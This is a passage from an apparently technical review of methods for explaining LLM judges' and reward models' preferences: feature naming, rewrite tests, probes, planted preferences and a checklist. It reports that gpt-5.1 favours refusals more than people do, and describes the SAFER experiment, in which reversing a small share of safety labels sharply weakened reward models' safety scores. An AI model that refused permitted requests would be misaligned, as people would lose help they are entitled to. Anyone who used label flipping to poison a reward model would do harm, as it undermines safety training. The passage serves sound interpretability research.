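For some differences, only the direction is reported, not the size. All three judges preferred replies that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred replies that showed flexibility and accepted uncertainty. Claude-sonnet-4.5 was the only judge that disfavored replies expressing a personal stance without a disclaimer about being an AI.

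A difference in the direction of an effect is better evidence that judges and people have different tastes than a difference in its size. Human labels come from many people and contain more noise, which shrinks every effect. If a judge and a group of people had identical tastes, but 10% of the human labels were reversed at random, a 20-point effect for the judge would shrink to 16 points for the people. Noise of this kind can't reverse the direction of an effect. The smaller gaps also need confirming on new data, because Wedgwood and colleagues picked out the features on which judges and people differed most.

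gpt-5.1 favours refusals more than people do, and Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of its 12-point preference for OpenAI replies. The preference therefore need not mean that gpt-5.1 recognises its own style. The feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where gpt-5.1 chose the OpenAI reply and people didn't. That is about twice the average for a feature, since four of the 32 features are active in each pair, but Wedgwood and colleagues don't report how often this one is active overall.

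On the Reddit forums, gpt-5.1 strongly tended to reject automated replies that pointed to outside resources, which users rated highly. On the academic forum, it tended to choose longer and more formal answers, while users tended to prefer short, informal ones. These findings need particular caution because gpt-5.1 and Reddit users agreed only 30% of the time. Noisy votes would move agreement towards 50%, not below it, so either the two have opposite preferences or something went wrong in preparing the data. If the human labels were reversed, true agreement would be about 70%, the same as on the general data, and the human effects would all have the wrong sign. The Reddit analysis by Movva and colleagues also found a preference for informal language, which is some evidence against a reversal. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their vote counts would show which explanation is correct.

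OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released successors to these models, so the effect sizes describe particular versions. To learn how a current judge differs from people, an analyst has to collect new verdicts from it, but can reuse the autoencoder and its feature names if the replies being judged are the same.

### When a name fits only part of a feature

A feature takes a continuous range of values, and a ten-word phrase can rarely describe the whole range. The published names show signs of this. On Reddit, a feature called "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises the win rate by 29 points, while another called "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lowers it by 10. Both names passed the fidelity test. The two features must differ in some way that affects votes, but a reader can't tell how from the names.

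Movva and colleagues accept that descriptions are incomplete, but they argue that the significance test removes the worst names and that the rest are a starting point for reading pairs across the feature's range. They did this for the sustainability feature, and reading the pairs changed the interpretation from a dislike of the subject to a dislike of irrelevance.

They also compared features across two autoencoders trained on HH-RLHF with different random seeds, and across two embedding models, and found similar names. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run, and they show only five examples for each comparison. One example matches a feature described as "does not provide concrete instructions" for a harmful or rude action with a feature for brief, unspecific replies, which is a different concept.

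An incomplete name matters most when someone quotes a change in win rate, because the regression measures the effect of the whole feature, but readers will attribute it to the trait in the name. Suppose that hedging changes a judge's win rate by 20 points, and that the sign of a feature called "hedges" matches actual hedging on 70% of active pairs. Hedging would then account for only 8 points of the feature's effect, because reply A hedges more in 70% of the positive pairs and 30% of the negative ones. If the measured change were 20 points, the other 12 would have to come from something else in the feature.

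An analyst can avoid this by naming the feature and then discarding its values. A language model labels which reply in each pair hedges more, as gpt-5-mini did for the comparison across datasets, and the regression uses those labels instead. The regression then estimates the effect of the concept as labelled, including on pairs where the feature was inactive. This requires one model call per pair and concept, and the analyst needs to check the labels against human judgment in the same way as labels for a concept bottleneck.

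## Testing whether the named concepts drive the decision

After naming a feature and estimating its effect, an analyst may report that "the judge prefers hedged replies". This could mean that hedging predicts the judge's choices, that a surrogate's output depends on its hedging score, or that the judge itself responds to hedging, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Suppose a judge always picks the longer reply, and the longer reply hedges more in 80% of pairs. Hedging then predicts the verdict correctly in 80% of new pairs. A surrogate whose only input is the hedging score will learn to give reply A an 80% chance of winning if A hedges more and a 20% chance if B does. Reversing the score moves the prediction by 60 percentage points, so the surrogate does use hedging. But removing a reply's caveats while keeping its length the same would never change the judge's verdict. Editing a score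 inside a surrogate tests the formula the analyst fitted, without involving the judge.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | True in this example? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging predicts the judge's choices | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Yes |
| The surrogate uses its hedging score | Editing the score and recomputing the surrogate's prediction | Yes |
| The judge responds to hedging | Changing the hedging in a reply and asking the judge again | No |

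Editing a concept score in a concept bottleneck model gives direct evidence about a decision only when that model makes the decision, for example when a developer uses it as the reward model. Even then, the edited score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage.

### Rewriting a reply and asking again

When the analyst can't inspect the judge's internals, the direct test is to change one concept in a reply, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and get a new verdict.

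Comparing existing responses with and without the concept is easier but unreliable. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also contain more typos. The difference in average reward between positive and negative responses then includes the effect of the typos, so it can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

Having a language model rewrite each response avoids this problem but creates another, because the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute it has to change. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice and compare the two rewrites. Let $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ be response $y$ rewritten without the concept and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ the same response rewritten with it. For a response that originally has the concept, the estimated effect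 on the reward $R$ is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

Suppose hedging adds 0.3 to a reply's reward, and the rewriter's polishing adds 0.2 whether it adds or removes hedging. If a hedged reply has a reward of 1.0, rewriting it without the hedging lowers the reward to 0.9, so comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of only 0.1. Putting the hedging back raises the reward to 1.2, and the difference between the two rewrites is the correct 0.3. For replies that didn't hedge originally, a single rewrite would give an effect of 0.5, which is too high.

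Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately from the concept. Rewrites that change hedging probably violate the first assumption, because removing caveats shortens a reply and adding them lengthens it. Rewriting twice doesn't cancel that difference, so the rewriting instructions should set a word count and the analyst should check the lengths of the rewrites.

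### Rewriting tests on reward models and judges

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of three reward models by rewriting responses. Each explanation names a behaviour that is more pronounced in the response with the higher reward. The researchers add this behaviour to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and rescore both with the same reward model. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

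The table shows the range of results across the three reward models. Contrastive Explanations is an older method that starts from a fixed list of attributes. The trained explainers are small language models that learned from previous rewriting tests which kinds of explanation tend to pass.

| Source of explanations | Predicts the preferred response | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
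| Contrastive Explanations | 72–74% | 25–30% | 26–28% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 46–50% | 44–47% | 35–38% |
| Trained explainers | 82–92% | 53–65% | 46–59% | 38–48% |

GPT-4o's explanations predicted the preferred response about three-quarters of the time but passed both rewriting tests only a little over a third of the time. The best trained explainer reached 92% preference accuracy, but more than half of its explanations failed at least one test. An analyst who measured only prediction would have greatly overestimated how many of these explanations were causally correct.

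Testing in both directions also gives some protection against side effects of the rewriting. If the rewriter improved every text, additions would pass and removals would fail. For the reward model FsfairX, GPT-4o's explanations passed the two tests 46% and 44% of the time. About 20% would have passed both if the results were independent, but 36% did. This suggests that some explanations identify behaviours the reward model responds to consistently. Even a behaviour that passes may have contributed little to the original difference in reward, because the two responses usually differ in other ways.

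Instructing a language-model judge to apply a criterion also doesn't guarantee that its verdict depends on that criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote one response intended to satisfy a stated criterion and another intended to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged both against that criterion. Its verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In some of the other pairs, Mistral's responses may not have differed as intended, although the researchers checked them. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the rate may not apply to current judges.

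An analyst also needs a rule for how large a change must be to count. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats a model's explanations as hypotheses and labels claims only by the measured results of editing prompts. It labels a claimed effect true if the edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change is at most 15. One true claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" affects whether a model misstates the function's range. These thresholds are too coarse for most preferences. In the deposit example, the invented weights predict that removing the caveats will lower reply A's win rate from 69% to 58%, and this rule would label that 11-point effect false. A threshold based on the effect size that the explanation predicts would be better, and the analyst should set it before running the test.

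### Evidence from inside the network

If the analyst has access to the judge's activations, editing them tests the judge itself. Mukherjee and Sitaram reversed verdicts by copying in activations from a run with the two answers swapped. They tried this at ten depths, with only 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The copied vector contains everything about the answers that differs between the runs, so this test locates information that determines the verdict but doesn't identify the concept responsible. To test hedging, the analyst would have to change the activations only along the hedging direction and, as a control, make an equal-sized change along a random direction.

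A probe is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the activations contain the information. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that trains linear classifiers on the last hidden layer of a frozen reward model to predict human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, which has two labels per property, the reward model GPM-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for a Llama 3.1 8B baseline. The gap was largest for harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%).

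These accuracies need to be compared with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. Probes on five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as we would expect if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and every probe always predicted it. If so, the result is no evidence that those models represent complexity.

Huo and colleagues also claim to identify which properties a reward model relies on for a particular response. They measure how far the response's hidden-layer vector is from the centre of each cluster of labelled examples. They take a short distance to a harmlessness centre to mean that the model relies on harmlessness. But this distance is calculated without the reward head. Suppose the head uses only the second coordinate, and a harmlessness centre lies at (3, 0). Responses at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) get the same reward, although one is 1 unit from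 the centre and the other about 6. A request for instructions to make a pipe bomb may lie close to the harmlessness examples only because those examples cover similar topics.

Huo and colleagues also used the distance to filter responses when training a language model with a reward model. They skipped responses that were far from every centre, and the resulting model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% without the filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. This supports using distance to flag responses on which the reward may be unreliable, but it doesn't show which property produced the reward.

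### SAFER

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested features by using them to select training data. They trained two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. Let $h_i^+$ be the total activation of feature $i$ over the chosen responses, and $h_i^-$ its total over the rejected ones. Each feature gets the score

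$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and 32 features received the top rating.

Shi and colleagues used these features to find the pairs in which the chosen response was most clearly safer, reversed the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench after reversing 5% of all labels. The reward-based method selected pairs by the difference between the two responses' rewards.

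| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Reward-based | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Only SAFER lowered the safety score without also lowering the chat score. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the 1B model's safety score to 83.1%. Removing the pairs that contributed least to safety changed the score much less. The best result came from removing 4% of the data, which raised the safety score by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. RewardBench's safety section has only about 740 pairs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

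Like the relabelling experiment by Movva and colleagues, this is good evidence that the features can be used to find the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety. It doesn't show that the original reward model used those features in its decisions, because Shi and colleagues changed the training labels and did not change the model's activations. They also tested the 32 features as a group, so the results don't confirm that any single feature is named correctly. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful material, but its score is +0.59, so it is more active in the chosen responses. It may respond to any mention of harm, including in refusals.

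### Planted preferences

When a method finds nothing, the analyst needs to know whether there was nothing to find or whether the method was too weak. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* provides a good model of how to investigate this. Its method looks for individual tastes in preference data. User $u$'s reward for a response with embedding $e$ is

$$r_u = e^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

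The columns of $V$ are reward directions common to all users, $\bar w$ holds the population's weights on them, and $\delta_u$ is the user's own deviation.

On the datasets PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own fitted direction predicted held-out choices no better than another user's, with an accuracy advantage of about 0.00. On a synthetic dataset of 60 users with known tastes, in which different users often preferred opposite responses, the advantage was 0.40, so the method can find individual preferences when they are strong. However, it matched only about half of the synthetic users to the right planted direction.

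Synthetic data may be easier than real data, so the researchers also planted a preference in PRISM's own embeddings. They removed any existing preference along one direction and added an artificial one, with opposite signs for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it, so the real data had enough pairs per user to detect a preference of this strength.

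However, the planted preference was very strong. Its size was half the median length of an embedding difference, or about 32 times the typical component of a difference along a random direction in this 4,096-dimensional space. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed weaker individual preferences. For example, Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment annotators differed in how much they liked lists, but accounting for these differences barely improved predictions. Planting progressively weaker preferences would show how small an effect the method can detect.

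### Directions that the data cannot identify

The columns of $V$ look like natural candidates for naming, but the choices don't determine them. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw$$

so replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every user's weights $w$ with $R^{-1}w$ leaves all predictions unchanged. The penalty terms in the training loss don't change either, because they depend only on the same products.

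Suppose a user has weights of 2 and 1 on two columns, $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $v_1$ is replaced with $v_1 + v_2$ and $v_2$ is unchanged, the user's weights become 2 and −1, since $2(v_1 + v_2) - v_2 = 2v_1 + v_2$. If an analyst had named $v_2$ "hedges", the user would appear to like hedging in one version and dislike it in the other, even though both versions predict the same choices. The researchers therefore interpret only the combined directions $V\bar w$ and $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$, which are the same in every version.

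PCA and sparse autoencoders avoid this ambiguity by adding a criterion, such as variance or sparsity, but that criterion comes from the analyst rather than from the judge's choices.

The directions used to name a concept also depend on which language model wrote the contrasting texts. Across the six concepts tested, the directions from two models' texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.667. The similarity was 0.953 for creativity but −0.248 for repetition, so the two models' texts would lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reward model likes repetition. Directions computed from separate halves of one model's texts had similarities of 0.85 or above, so random variation between examples doesn't explain the disagreement. An analyst can average the directions from several models' texts, or at least report which model wrote them.

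### What a difference of scores cannot express

The surrogate that Wedgwood and colleagues trained cannot reproduce a judge's position bias, as noted earlier. If the two replies have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, swapping them only changes the sign of the difference:

$$\sigma(s_1 - s_2) = 1 - \sigma(s_2 - s_1)$$

The predicted chance that the second reply wins therefore averages exactly 50% over the two orders of each pair. Among the actual judges, claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the second reply 61.2% of the time, gpt-5.1 53.1% and gemini-3-flash-preview 52.1%.

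If claude-sonnet-4.5 always gave the same answer to the same prompt, picking the second reply 61.2% of the time would mean that it did so in both orders for at least 22.4% of pairs. For those pairs, a surrogate that uses only the replies' content can match the judge in only one of the two orders, so it could match at most 88.8% of all decisions.

Adding a constant $b$ to the score difference allows for a general preference for one position. With $b = 0.46$, the surrogate gives the second of two equally good replies a 61% chance of being preferred. A constant can't represent a position bias that varies with the topic or the replies' length. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders is more informative, because the analyst can then explain the consistent verdicts and report the share of inconsistent ones separately.

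### A checklist

An analyst can run these tests in order, starting with the one that takes the least effort, and continue only if the explanation passes.

1. Predict held-out choices, keeping all pairs with the same prompt on one side of the split. Then read the raw inputs, because a data error can produce excellent predictions. In the published code for LoRe, an earlier method for modelling individual preferences, the rejected responses contained stray brackets and quotation marks that the chosen ones lacked. Held-out accuracy was about 0.98 and fell to about 0.59 after the Reward Basis Decomposition researchers fixed the formatting.

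2. Repeat the analysis with random directions and with shuffled labels. When the same researchers reversed each label with a probability of one half, accuracy fell to 0.506 on PRISM and 0.498 on Community Alignment, as it should. Beating random directions is necessary but may not mean much. The population direction matched 7 of 11 named concepts better than chance, but its largest cosine similarity was 0.077, so that concept accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length.

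3. Refit with different random seeds and on separate halves of the data, and compare predictions as well as directions. Ten seeds gave almost identical directions once training had converged, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but only 0.82 when training stopped too early. Directions fitted to two separate groups of users had a similarity of just 0.37, yet their scores correlated at 0.92. In such a case the predictions are reliable, but a name based on the direction may not be.

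4. Plant a concept of known strength in the real data and check that the method recovers and names it. Then weaken it until recovery fails. A negative result rules out only effects above that strength.

5. Rewrite the replies and ask the original judge again, in both orders. Add the concept where it is missing and remove it where it is present, and include some rewrites that leave the concept alone to measure the rewriter's side effects. Detecting a fall in win rate from 69% to 58% with 80% probability takes about 300 pairs in each condition if the analyst treats the two conditions as independent samples. Comparing each pair with its own rewrite usually takes fewer.
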